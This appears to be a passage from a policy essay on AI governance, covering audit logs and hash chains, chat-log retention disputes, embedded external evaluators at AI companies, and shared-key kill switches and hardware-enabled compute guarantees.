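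The digital rights group EFF supported Anthropic in court and welcomed Lin's decision, but it wants Congress to protect privacy by statute rather than leave companies to set the limits. In *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026), it argues that people's exposure to surveillance should not depend on closed-door contract talks between the military and an AI company.

EFF and Hegseth therefore agree that a company's preferences are a poor basis for such decisions, but they disagree about which elected officials should make them. Hegseth would let the executive do whatever existing law allows, while EFF wants the legislature to make the law more restrictive. EFF has the better answer for surveillance, because a legislature debates in public and its rules remain in force when the president or the supplier changes.

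Congress hasn't passed such a law, and until it does, a supplier's refusal may be one of the few restraints. Refusing is expensive, though. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and other contractors have probably noticed. Anthropic's limits also apply only to its own models, and Hegseth told Amodei in February that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. A law would bind the government whichever supplier it chose, including when an agency downloaded an open-weight model and had no supplier to refuse it.

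## Audit logs and who may read them

If a contract or a law limits how an AI system may be used, someone has to be able to check that its users complied. Anthropic couldn't check this for the American military because it couldn't see what the military typed. A log that Anthropic could read would have solved that problem, but it would also have given an AI company a record of military planning.

### What a log holds

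An AI log can hold the account name, the time, the user's prompt, the model's output and any action the model took, such as sending an email or deleting a file. It can also record what the company's own staff do, such as opening a customer's conversation.

Designers have to choose between keeping the content of conversations and keeping only *metadata*, or information about the conversations, such as who used the model and when. Suppose somebody uses a model to look for flaws in a hospital's software. Metadata might show that account 52 was active for 40 minutes on Tuesday night, which could help the hospital notice a stolen password. Only the content would show whether the user was repairing the software or attacking it, but it also includes everything else the user typed. Cloud companies' usage records are mostly metadata, so they reveal far less about a person than a chatbot's logs.

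The retention period determines how far back a reader can look. If a company deletes conversations after 30 days, someone who steals the logs or gets them through a court order can read roughly the last month. If the company keeps them for two years, that person can read about 24 times as much.

The company also decides who may read the log and whether to record each time someone reads it. Estonia lets people check online which officials have looked at their data in some state databases, so an official who looks up a neighbour out of curiosity risks being caught. A chatbot company could likewise let its users see who has looked at their data.

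### Detecting changes with a hash chain

A log is poor evidence if its keeper can secretly rewrite it. Designers often guard against this with *hashes*, short codes that a program calculates from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing a single letter gives a completely different one. With a good program, nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same hash. In a *hash chain*, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. This example uses invented hashes, much shorter than real ones.

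| Entry | What happened | Hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00, Chen opens customer 52's chat | none | 4A7 |
| 2 | 09:05, Chen exports the chat | 4A7 | C19 |
| 3 | 09:30, Chen logs out | C19 | 8E2 |

Suppose Chen later changes "exports" to "closes" in entry 2. The hash of entry 2 is then no longer C19, but entry 3 still contains C19, so anyone who recalculates the hashes will notice. Chen could put the new hash into entry 3, but that would change entry 3's own hash, so in a longer log Chen would have to update every later entry too.

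Someone who controls the whole log can change an entry and recalculate the hashes in seconds. The company therefore needs to send the latest hash regularly to somebody outside, such as an auditor. If the auditor received 8E2 as the hash for entry 3 at ten o'clock and that entry now has a different hash, somebody has altered the log. The auditor only needs to keep these short codes, not copies of anyone's conversations.

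The company can delete conversations without breaking the chain. It stores them separately and puts only their hashes in the chain, each calculated from the conversation and a long random number. After 30 days it erases the conversation and the number. If the hash were calculated from the conversation alone, someone could guess a short prompt about an illness, calculate its hash and see whether it matched.

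A hash chain can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. The Athens intruders could switch off the log before they gave a command, and a hash chain would still have linked the entries on either side of the gap. It also can't show that an entry was true when it was written, or control how people use the log. A secret police force that wants to punish people for what they ask a chatbot benefits from an unaltered record as much as a court does.

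### Whose acts the log covers and who reads it

Entry 1 shows that Chen opened customer 52's chat. A privacy regulator could use the entry to penalise Chen for snooping. Chen's managers could use it to find out who leaked the chat to a newspaper, even if the leak exposed a crime. A foreign spy could learn from it that the company was interested in customer 52, much as stolen wiretap records can show whom the police suspect.

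A log makes it possible to hold powerful people to account if it covers what they did and somebody they don't control can read it. Many logs also cover what users did, and any record of users' actions exposes them if the company or the government can read it.

The European Union's AI Act aims mainly at accountability. The logs it requires from high-risk systems should help companies and authorities spot dangers and trace what went wrong. The Act leaves most of the contents to the designers, but it is more specific about *remote biometric identification*, such as software that looks for a wanted person's face in a crowd. Logs of these systems must include at least:

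- when each use started and ended;
- which database the system searched;
- the input, such as a face, that produced a match;
- who verified the result.

A defence lawyer could use such a log to find the officers who confirmed a wrong match, and the police could use thousands of entries to reconstruct where somebody had been. The Act favours the authorities, who can demand the logs if they give reasons. People assessed by a system have no equivalent right, though they can ask for an explanation of some decisions. The minimum retention period is only six months, so a job applicant who complains about a rejection after eight months may find that the employer has deleted the log. The Act doesn't cover systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes.

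These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, the companies that make and use these systems have more freedom to decide how well anyone can check on them.

### The ChatGPT orders

In December 2023 the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement. ChatGPT's logs could show how often the chatbot had reproduced the newspaper's articles. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve the output logs it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI normally erased a chat within 30 days after the user deleted it, but now it had to keep these chats indefinitely, including those deleted because they were embarrassing or confidential. The order did not affect business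 customers whose contracts ruled out storage.

One user asked to join the case to object, but Wang denied the request. OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended that September. In November, Wang ordered the company to give the newspapers' side 20 million consumer chats after removing identifying details. OpenAI wanted to search the chats itself and hand over only the relevant ones, arguing that 99.99% had nothing to do with the case. Wang rejected that proposal in December, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026.

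The newspapers had a good argument for seeing the whole sample. OpenAI's figure implies that about 2,000 of the 20 million chats were relevant, but the newspapers could hardly rely on the company they were suing to identify them. They also needed the irrelevant chats to work out how common copying was. Still, strangers could read conversations that users had thought were private. Removing names helps only partly, because people describe their own jobs, families and illnesses to chatbots.

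The court used the logs to hold a very powerful company to account, and exposed the company's users to do so. This could happen without the court or the newspapers having any interest in the users.

### Thirty days of conversations

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it adopted a policy of storing all prompts and answers for at least 30 days, even when customers used the models through another company's cloud. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, this policy overrode existing agreements not to store anything.

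Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that sophisticated attackers can spread their work over many sessions and accounts. They might use one account to ask which software a bank uses, another to ask about a flaw in that software, and a third to request code to test the flaw. Each request looks routine, so a program that checks each one and immediately discards it will miss the pattern.

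A user called pseudosavant quotes the launch terms in the forum thread *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*. In them, Anthropic promised to use the data only for safety and to record each time its staff looked at it. This access log helps users if someone other than the staff named in it checks it. Under Anthropic's *Covered Models*, data is deleted after 30 days unless it is needed for a safety investigation or the company is legally required to keep it. The ChatGPT order shows how large the legal exception can become.

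Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found storage hard to accept. Less than three months after the launch, Anthropic announced a replacement, which it developed with more than 100 customers, including some of the largest American banks. Customers can keep the logs in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software still looks for signs of misuse but sends warnings to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to read the conversations. The system was due in phases from autumn 2026. In the meantime, Anthropic lets eligible organisations use Fable without storage, though it can withdraw this option.

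This is a clear improvement for a bank that worries about stolen passwords or a rogue employee. It works less well if the customer is the danger, because the customer then receives the warning about its own conduct. Anthropic still has other defences, including classifiers that check requests as they arrive. The bank's employees may be no better off, since their employer can now search what they typed.

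As in the ChatGPT case, the people with the most bargaining power got the most privacy. A bank can negotiate over who holds its logs, while someone using the ordinary Claude app gets the standard terms.

OpenAI had announced a different approach the month before. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* describes a system meant to monitor for misuse without retaining customers' prompts and outputs. If the system catches attacks spread over many accounts as reliably as stored logs do, companies will have much less reason to keep the conversations.

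### Character.AI's chats for sale

Character.AI offered companion chatbots that played a friend, a partner or a fictional character. Users told them things they might not have told another person. Investors once valued the company at more than $1 billion, but it announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. Its creditors could then hope to make money from the users' chats. The attorneys general of 42 American states and territories objected to a sale of the chats.

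In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, which still needed the court's approval. Character.AI says the service will keep running and that users' data will move with it, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

There is a reasonable case for transferring the chats, since many users want their companion to remember them and deleting the history would destroy what they valued about the service. But they confided in one company, and another may soon hold what they wrote. The default matters a great deal, as it does with an expiring licence. If the buyer gets every adult's chats unless the adult objects, it will get far more than if it needed each user's consent, including the chats of people who stopped using the service years ago and never heard about the bankruptcy. A hash chain would have made no difference here, because a log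 can be sold without being altered.

### Are logs the most neutral mechanism?

Logs are arguably more neutral than the other three mechanisms. A log doesn't stop anyone by itself, and several people can read it at once. It also has more uses, since a full record of conversations would help a fraud investigator, a censor, an advertiser and a divorce lawyer.

The easiest way to build a log favours companies over their users. Every prompt passes through the company's servers, where software can record it automatically, but managers make many important decisions in meetings and private conversations that no software records. A company that logs only what is easy to log will therefore have a much fuller record of its users than of its managers. Designers can reduce the imbalance, for example by making employees enter a reason before they open a customer's chat, but such features get built only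 if someone makes them a priority.

A log also gives a new principal access to information from before the takeover, unlike a kill switch, which can stop only the machines that are running now. Someone who takes over two years of chats can read what people wrote when they trusted the previous owner. Users may become more careful afterward, but they can't take back what they have already written.

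A full record of conversations is fairly neutral among its readers, but it favors them over the people they read about. Because it is useful to almost any principal, a change of principal is very risky. A log that covers only staff access to users' data is less neutral but better for most users, because it helps people investigate the company much more than it helps them investigate its users.

### Outside readers at Anthropic and OpenAI

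In autumn 2026 two leading AI developers agreed to let outsiders read some of their internal records. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic argued that publishing everything relevant to its safety work would help attackers or competitors, so it would let evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

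These readers can look at records of what the models did as well as what the company did. Transluce, for example, will get many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and METR will get samples from OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. The terms differ considerably. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) and a Ukrainian report on the arrangement by Sizov (2026) describe METR's terms. The other terms come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and from an Apollo statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

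| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Much like that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | A handful of models and selected tests; OpenAI decides on requests for more | Selected models and records |
| What the company may remove | Material in predefined categories, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
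| Other limits on publication | No veto for Anthropic | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally | Nothing based on talks with employees, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| What the assessor may say about the limits | Whether it thinks a redaction is justified | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions | How they affected its conclusions |

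OpenAI can also ask for a delay in publication. The ban on results about internal models may matter more, because a company's strongest models are often unreleased. Transluce's full findings will at least go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take disputes over redactions there too. Transluce calls the committee independent, but it still belongs to the organisation under assessment.

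Anthropic's terms look better as written, though the company decides what falls into the categories. The first big test was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment, a much broader right than the categories it had announced three weeks earlier would have given it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

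That may be a good reason for secrecy, since Anthropic's rivals could use its research methods. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same reason, and the public can't check which it was. METR could freely share its main conclusions and list the important evidence it had to leave out. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an earlier exercise in which the companies also decided which non-public information METR could disclose. Even with the gaps, the October findings led some people in the field to call for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

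At OpenAI the dispute is more about what the assessors can see. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access does not compare to that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

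The Slack messages would have been especially useful because they are one of the few automatic records of what a company's own staff think and decide. Without them or the chance to talk freely with staff, assessors learn a good deal about the models but much less about the people in charge of them.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain the limits of its work publicly as essential, and Apollo has already used that right. By 4 December, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), it was calling its access too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had treated the job as covering one part of one model's training. An assessor who can say this publicly is more useful than one who has to stay silent, even if neither can see the missing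 records.

Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank cannot remove its examiners. In September, Gyges (2026) objected in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had, and that some METR staff had close social ties to employees of AI companies. Under the October terms, Anthropic cannot veto a report, but METR does not have the legal standing of a bank examiner. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

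## Sharing control among several parties

METR can read Anthropic's records only as long as Anthropic lets it. A company would find it harder to escape a restraint if it needed other people's consent to remove it. Governments pose the same problem on a larger scale, since nobody knows who will win an election or lead a coup twenty years from now. This raises the question of whether a control mechanism could be safe even under a principal nobody would choose.

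Designers have suggested several ways to make it safer:

- Threshold signatures spread the power to act over several key holders.
- Special hardware could prove that a developer had kept a rule without revealing anything else.
- A treaty, or the chip itself, could restrict the mechanism to a narrow purpose fixed in advance.
- Open standards let outsiders check a design for hidden features.
- Courts can review how people have used the mechanism.

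### Keys that work only together

Suppose five institutions share a kill switch and any three of them can use it. The simplest method is to store five public keys in each chip and have the chip count valid signatures. Cryptographers can also split one secret key into five shares. In a toy version, the secret is the number 7, hidden in the curve y = x² + 2x + 7, which has a height of 7 at x = 0. Each holder gets one of the heights at x = 1 to 5, which are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. Only one curve of the form y = ax² + bx + c passes through any three of those points, so three holders can work out the curve and find the 7. Two holders learn nothing about the secret, because a curve of this form could pass through their two points and have any height at x = 0.

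Real systems use very large numbers, and the holders can sign a message together without anyone assembling the key. This method would have improved the Clipper chip, whose split keys gave no protection once the two agencies had released them. Holders of a threshold key keep their shares, so each use requires a new agreement.

The internet already depends on a key that several people control together. The domain name system turns names such as example.org into numerical addresses, and a *root key* helps computers detect forged entries. Filip's slides for network engineers describe two sites with seven officers each. Staff use the key at four filmed ceremonies a year, each attended by at least three officers. APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), an account by one of the community's representatives, explains that the key sits in devices that never connect to a network and can destroy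 the key if they detect tampering.

Strangers from many countries can share a key for routine work on a fixed schedule, as they do with the root key, but in an emergency there might not be time to fly three people to Virginia.

### Five holders and one switch

Suppose each of five holders has a 10% chance of trying to misuse a kill switch, and these chances are independent. Suppose also that each would agree to a justified shutdown with probability 80%. The chance that exactly three try to misuse it is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.81%, because there are ten ways to pick three holders from five. Adding the cases with four or five gives 0.86%. The same method gives the other figures:

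| Signatures needed | Risk of misuse | Chance that a justified shutdown succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 99.97% |
| 2 of 5 | 8% | 99% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 94% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 74% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 33% |

A single holder would give a 10% risk of misuse and an 80% chance of a justified shutdown. Requiring three of five holders to agree is better on both counts. Letting any one of the five act alone is much more dangerous than having a single holder, and requiring all five to agree makes the switch unreliable when people need it.

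These results depend heavily on the holders deciding independently. Suppose three of the five are close allies who always vote together, with the same 10% and 80% chances as before. The system then works as if it had a single holder. The risk of misuse under the three-of-five rule rises from 0.9% to 10%, because the allies need nobody else, and the chance of a justified shutdown falls from 94% to 80%, because the other two can't act without them.

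Pressure that affects all the holders at once does similar damage, even when they are not allies. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a panic, perhaps after a terrorist attack, in which each holder becomes 50% likely to support an unjustified shutdown. Averaged over calm and panic, each holder's chance of misusing control rises only from 10% to 12%. But the chance that at least three of the five do so almost quadruples, to 3.3%, and most of that risk comes from the panic.

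Choosing holders with opposing interests, the obvious remedy, would also bring disagreement about which shutdowns are justified. If each holder's chance of agreeing to a justified shutdown fell from 80% to 60%, at least three of five would agree only 68% of the time.

### Hardware that proves only agreed facts

Rival key holders would agree more often if they could trust the evidence, but no government wants to show a rival its best AI models. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a short memo, proposed chips that could check compliance by themselves. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, developed the idea. Their design would work like this:

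1. A manufacturer seals an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the *guarantee processor*. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through this processor.
2. While a model trains, the guarantee processors on thousands of chips keep count of the computing and exchange signed totals.
3. They combine the totals into one signed statement, for example that the training used less than an agreed number of operations. A rival government can check the signature but doesn't learn the exact number or anything about the model's design.
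4. If somebody breaks into the enclosure, sensors wipe the secret keys, so the chip can no longer sign anything. A stricter version also destroys the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.
5. Every three months or so, the guarantee processor needs new firmware, and without it the processor blocks the AI chip.

The break-in sensors and the fuses would be separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could set them off remotely. The deadline for new firmware needs a trustworthy clock, because an owner who could stop the clock would never have to update. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists such a clock among the requirements.

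Step 5 is optional in a version that only verifies claims. Petrie and colleagues argue that this version would give states no new coercive power, and that a chip's owner could always refuse to prove something. That is true of the hardware, but a data centre that would lose its supply of chips by refusing has little real choice. Still, proving claims this way would reveal much less than opening its records to inspectors.

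Both sides would also have to trust the device. An open design helps, because any government can look for hidden features. Gomes suggests opening the standard for proving claims while letting companies keep their engineering private, so that no single firm or country controls compliance. But Aarne and Petrie (2025) warn in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that subtle weaknesses can survive in a published design, and mention suspicions that the NSA put some into two American encryption standards.

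Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each build a guarantee processor for the same device, which would lock if the processors' outputs differed. A third country could then trust the device as long as it didn't expect the blocs to conspire. This would make secret cheating harder, but either bloc could stop the other's chips by building in a fault that produced a mismatch.

A published design also doesn't prove that a particular chip follows it. Aarne and Petrie would have inspectors take apart about one finished device in a thousand. If someone had slipped in 1,000 doctored devices, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. With 100 doctored devices, the chance would be about 10%. Sampling could help prevent secret training on a huge scale, but it is a poor defence against model theft, because stealing a model might take only one doctored device.

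The 2024 memo predicted that these chips would make registries, location checks and inspections unnecessary. In 2025, Aarne and Petrie concluded that an international scheme would need a chip registry, supervised factories and probably some inspections. Someone would therefore still have to send inspectors, although flexHEG would reduce what they had to see.

The memo also expressed hope for convincing prototypes by the end of 2025, but in April 2026 Ansari still said the design needed research. Ansari points out that one guarantee processor is easier to shield than many scattered parts but creates a single point of failure. The alternative in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, and could later require several independent bodies to approve its use. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier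 AI*, experts' estimates for hardware that rival states could rely on range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

Even a perfect device couldn't detect its user's purpose, so it would have the same trouble as Fable 5's classifiers in distinguishing defenders from attackers.

### One signature to keep a chip running

Aarne and Petrie would also use shared control to protect the owners of chips. Each chip would need a licence that expires, but any one of several major states could renew it with a signature. Nobody could disable the chip unless all of those states refused to sign.

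This is the last row of the table, with refusals in place of signatures. If five states each had a 10% chance of wrongly refusing, the chance that all five would do so would be one in 100,000. But if each had an 80% chance of refusing a dangerous developer, all five would refuse and stop it only 33% of the time.

Even 33% is too optimistic for the most important cases, because states care whose chips they are disabling. The US would probably license an American developer's chips even if the others objected, and China would probably do the same for a Chinese developer. The switch would therefore rarely stop the companies most likely to build the most powerful systems. It would mainly work against groups that no major state wanted to protect, such as terrorists, and even they could keep their chips running by stealing one of the five keys.

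The proposal also weakens another use of licences that Aarne and Petrie describe. If a government hid chips in a secret data centre and claimed to have lost them, other governments might want to deny the missing chips a licence. Those governments couldn't block the chips if the government that hid them could license them itself.

For a small country, however, this design would be far better than an American kill switch. The country would need only one willing signer, and if that signer demanded a favour, it could ask another. The design protects chip owners well because it makes the switch hard to use, so whether it is a good design depends on whether one worries more about the switch being abused or about being unable to use it when necessary.

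### ICANN and the Russian domains

ICANN is a nonprofit that coordinates the internet's domain names and manages the root key. Governments, companies, engineers and civil groups take part in its work. Four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke domains such as .ru, help revoke their security certificates, and shut down root servers in Moscow and Saint Petersburg, according to Digital Watch's *Ukraine asks ICANN to cut Russia off from the domain space*.

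ICANN refused within days. Its chief executive, Göran Marby, replied that globally agreed policies did not let ICANN disconnect domains on its own (Lischewski, 2022, *More than Names and Numbers?*). He wrote that ICANN's mission did not extend to punishing parts of the internet, "regardless of the provocations". The organisation that manages internet addresses in Europe refused a similar request.

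ICANN's refusal is good evidence that a shared body can resist a sympathetic request for a new use of its powers. ICANN had a narrow purpose and could cite rules that predated the dispute. It also had practical reasons to refuse. Experts argued that disconnection would leave Russians with little besides state propaganda, and some commentators thought it would destroy ICANN's standing as a neutral organisation.

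But Ukraine had no power over ICANN, so this was a fairly easy test. ICANN is a Californian corporation, and until 2016 it had a formal mandate from the US government. CircleID's *Senate letter to ICANN board showcases critical misunderstanding* (2016) notes that ICANN must obey American sanctions when it collects money. An American court order would be a much harder test. SWIFT faced a similar test when it received American subpoenas.

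Lischewski distinguishes two ideas of what makes such a body legitimate. Many engineers value independence from governments and a network that works, while governments care more about having a say through fair procedures. A five-key switch might satisfy governments and still alarm engineers, because states could hold all five keys.

### Inspectors and the governments behind them

Gomes describes the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency as mostly accounting. Inspectors check how much nuclear material a country holds, and they use seals and cameras to find out whether anyone has moved it. How often they make routine inspections depends on the type of facility and the amount of material, so a routine inspection doesn't mean the agency suspects the country of wrongdoing. The agency can also request a special inspection if it lacks the information it needs. If a country breaks its obligations,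 the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council, but only governments can impose sanctions or export controls.

Separating inspection from punishment limits the harm a bad principal could do by gaining influence over the agency. The agency could produce a false report, but it couldn't switch off a reactor. The drawback is that a true report may achieve nothing if the major powers disagree. The system also treats countries unequally, because the treaty behind it accepts the nuclear weapons of five states and forbids them to the other members. A body that controlled compute could easily start with a similar division between countries that already had powerful AI and those that did not.

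The UN inspectorate in Iraq, UNSCOM, is a more worrying precedent. It looked for banned weapons after the 1991 Gulf War and answered to the Security Council. In January 1999, *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (Lynch, 1999) reported in the Boston Globe that American intelligence had worked under UN cover to eavesdrop on the units that protected Saddam Hussein. The Washington Post published a similar story. Kofi Annan's spokesman replied that the secretary-general had only rumours and no evidence (United Nations, *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM*, 1999).

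The American government soon confirmed part of the story. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, it had installed equipment to intercept coded Iraqi radio messages at UNSCOM's request. It gave UNSCOM's leaders the intercepts relevant to disarmament and kept other material. Officials blamed Iraq, arguing that the same units guarded both the weapons and the regime. CBS News reported that a spokesman also denied that intelligence gathered to support UNSCOM had been used to try to change the regime.

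A more serious allegation followed in March. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* summarises a Washington Post report that American technicians had hidden antennas in UNSCOM's video equipment in 1996. The antennas allegedly picked up Iraqi military communications unrelated to banned weapons. American spokesmen would not comment directly. Annan and two successive heads of UNSCOM said they knew of no such operation.

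These reports came after Iraq had stopped the inspections in 1998, but they made it harder to defend UNSCOM, which the Security Council replaced at the end of 1999. A UN panel recommended that inspectors be UN employees where possible, rather than experts on loan from governments, and that monitoring serve only the council's resolutions.

The council's members shared formal authority over UNSCOM, but this did not help, because one member supplied the equipment and kept some of what it collected. If the March report was true, a majority vote could not have prevented the misuse, because those entitled to vote did not know about it. A device that could prove only the facts Iraq and the UN had agreed to check would have been more useful, provided both could inspect it for antennas. A treaty body for AI would be open to similar misuse if it relied on American companies' chips and software to monitor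 everyone else.

Courts are another possible safeguard, but they often have no power over bodies that several parties run together. UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, and American courts dismissed the victims' case because the UN has legal immunity. Lischewski remarks that Haitians would like to know how to hold the UN accountable. Gomes wants civil groups to have seats in any body that oversees AI hardware, access to its logs, and the right to challenge its decisions before independent reviewers. The reviewers would need a way to enforce their rulings. Under Aarne and Petrie's licensing plan, a treaty could give them their own key, which could keep chips running but could not stop them by itself.

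### Could strict control entrench authoritarian rule?

The case for sharing control assumes that the mechanism should exist. Some critics argue that strict control of compute is too dangerous to build at all, whoever is supposed to run it.

Uranium has few uses, so inspectors can control it without watching everyone who uses electricity. AI chips have many legitimate uses, and nobody knows how to block dangerous uses without intruding on the legitimate ones. Anyone who controlled the chips could therefore learn a lot about research, business and political life, and could deny computing to opponents. A government already weakening its courts and elections might never lose office if it gained this power. Gomes takes the risk seriously too, citing Vipra's warning that surveillance tools tend to be put to new uses.

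Whether compute rules would affect only a few dozen frontier developers, as reassurances about them claim, depends on where the limits are set. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes to ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring by the authorities of a coalition of states, which would also locate existing chips and track new ones. Ten chips that each averaged 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would reach 10²² in about 29 days. A university department or a small company could do that, so the reassurance does not hold for this proposal.

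One reply is that uncontrolled AI may also concentrate power. Aarne and Petrie describe a feedback loop in which a country with better AI uses it to develop still better AI, until its rivals cannot catch up. That country might gain decisive military power, and a rival that expected this might attack first. They suggest that states could limit the loop by capping their computing power, sharing access to leading models or giving one another vetoes over large training runs. They add that governments convinced of a danger on the scale of nuclear weapons will impose some oversight anyway, and that flexHEG could make that oversight more private and more widely shared.

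The danger of an AI race is a good reason to want some limits, but it supports shared limits much better than control by one state. If a single government could stop everyone else's training and continue its own, the world would face the dangers of both an AI race and control by one state. The prediction that governments will act anyway is less persuasive, because they are more likely to impose strict control if the hardware for it is already in every chip.

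Sharing control also protects states from one another much better than it protects people from states. If five governments must approve every rule, none can easily use the system against the other four. But all five might want a rule that helps them censor their own citizens, and a threshold signature would not prevent it. The critics' argument is therefore strong against a scheme that covers groups of as few as ten chips, even if many states run it, but much weaker against one that only verifies facts about the few largest data centres.

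### Who can rewrite the rules

FlexHEG is flexible so that governments can respond to new risks without replacing the chips. The same flexibility would let a future group of governments use the chips for purposes that nobody had agreed to. In Aarne and Petrie's basic plan, every *approver* (a major state or group of states) must sign any change to the rules. Smaller states could form a bloc that shares one signature.

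Requiring every approver's consent makes bad rules hard to pass, but it also lets the most risk-tolerant approver block stricter ones. And if the approvers can't agree on a firmware update, every chip locks when the old version expires. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let some of the approvers extend the existing rules. If one signature is enough for an extension, a state can publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for its own data centres. Chips could report which rules they were running, though a state could claim that some chips had been lost. If there are three approvers and an extension needs two, any two can threaten to let the chips lock unless the third gives them what they want.

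Majority voting would be faster, but it would let a coalition pass a rule that slowed a type of chip used mainly in one country. Aarne and Petrie concede that there is no clear way to guarantee neutral rules.

They also consider setting some limits that later votes couldn't change. A chip could always allow any computation that runs on a small enough group of chips, which they compare to a bill of rights. Or it could accept only changes that made the rules more permissive. These are the most direct answers to a bad future principal, because they would still work if every approver became hostile. But a guaranteed minimum of computation is technically very hard to build, and rules that can only be loosened can't be tightened when a new danger is discovered. Gomes would instead make rules lapse unless governments renewed them, which helps only if some of those governments are still willing to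 refuse renewal.

States can also leave the agreement. In Aarne and Petrie's simple model of two rivals, keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side, while losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. Cheating is the better choice if the value of winning, times the chance of avoiding catastrophe, times the cheat's chance of winning, is more than 1. If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, a state should cheat only if its chance of winning is above 74%. If winning is worth 2, that threshold falls to 56%. An agreement could therefore be stable between cautious governments but collapse if one of them got a more ambitious leader.

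### Who hosts the hardware

IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists people from Trinidad and Tobago, Uruguay and Benin who have held shares or offices in the root-key system. But both sites that hold the key are in the United States, in Virginia and California. The foreign representatives can refuse to attend a ceremony, but they can't stop American officials from closing the buildings.

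The same problem would arise in the factories that make AI hardware, where manufacturers would install the approvers' public keys. Aarne and Petrie want representatives of each major bloc on site, and suggest that states could divide up the supply chain so that no bloc could make the chips alone. The UN Scientific Advisory Board mentions *neutral data centres*, which rival states would build and guard together for their most sensitive computing, though these would still have to stand in some country and draw power from its grid.

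Shared keys can prevent a foreign government from remotely shutting down a country's chips, but only if the chips are in that country. If the country rents chips abroad, the host government can still cut off their electricity, even if disabling the chips themselves would require several parties' signatures.
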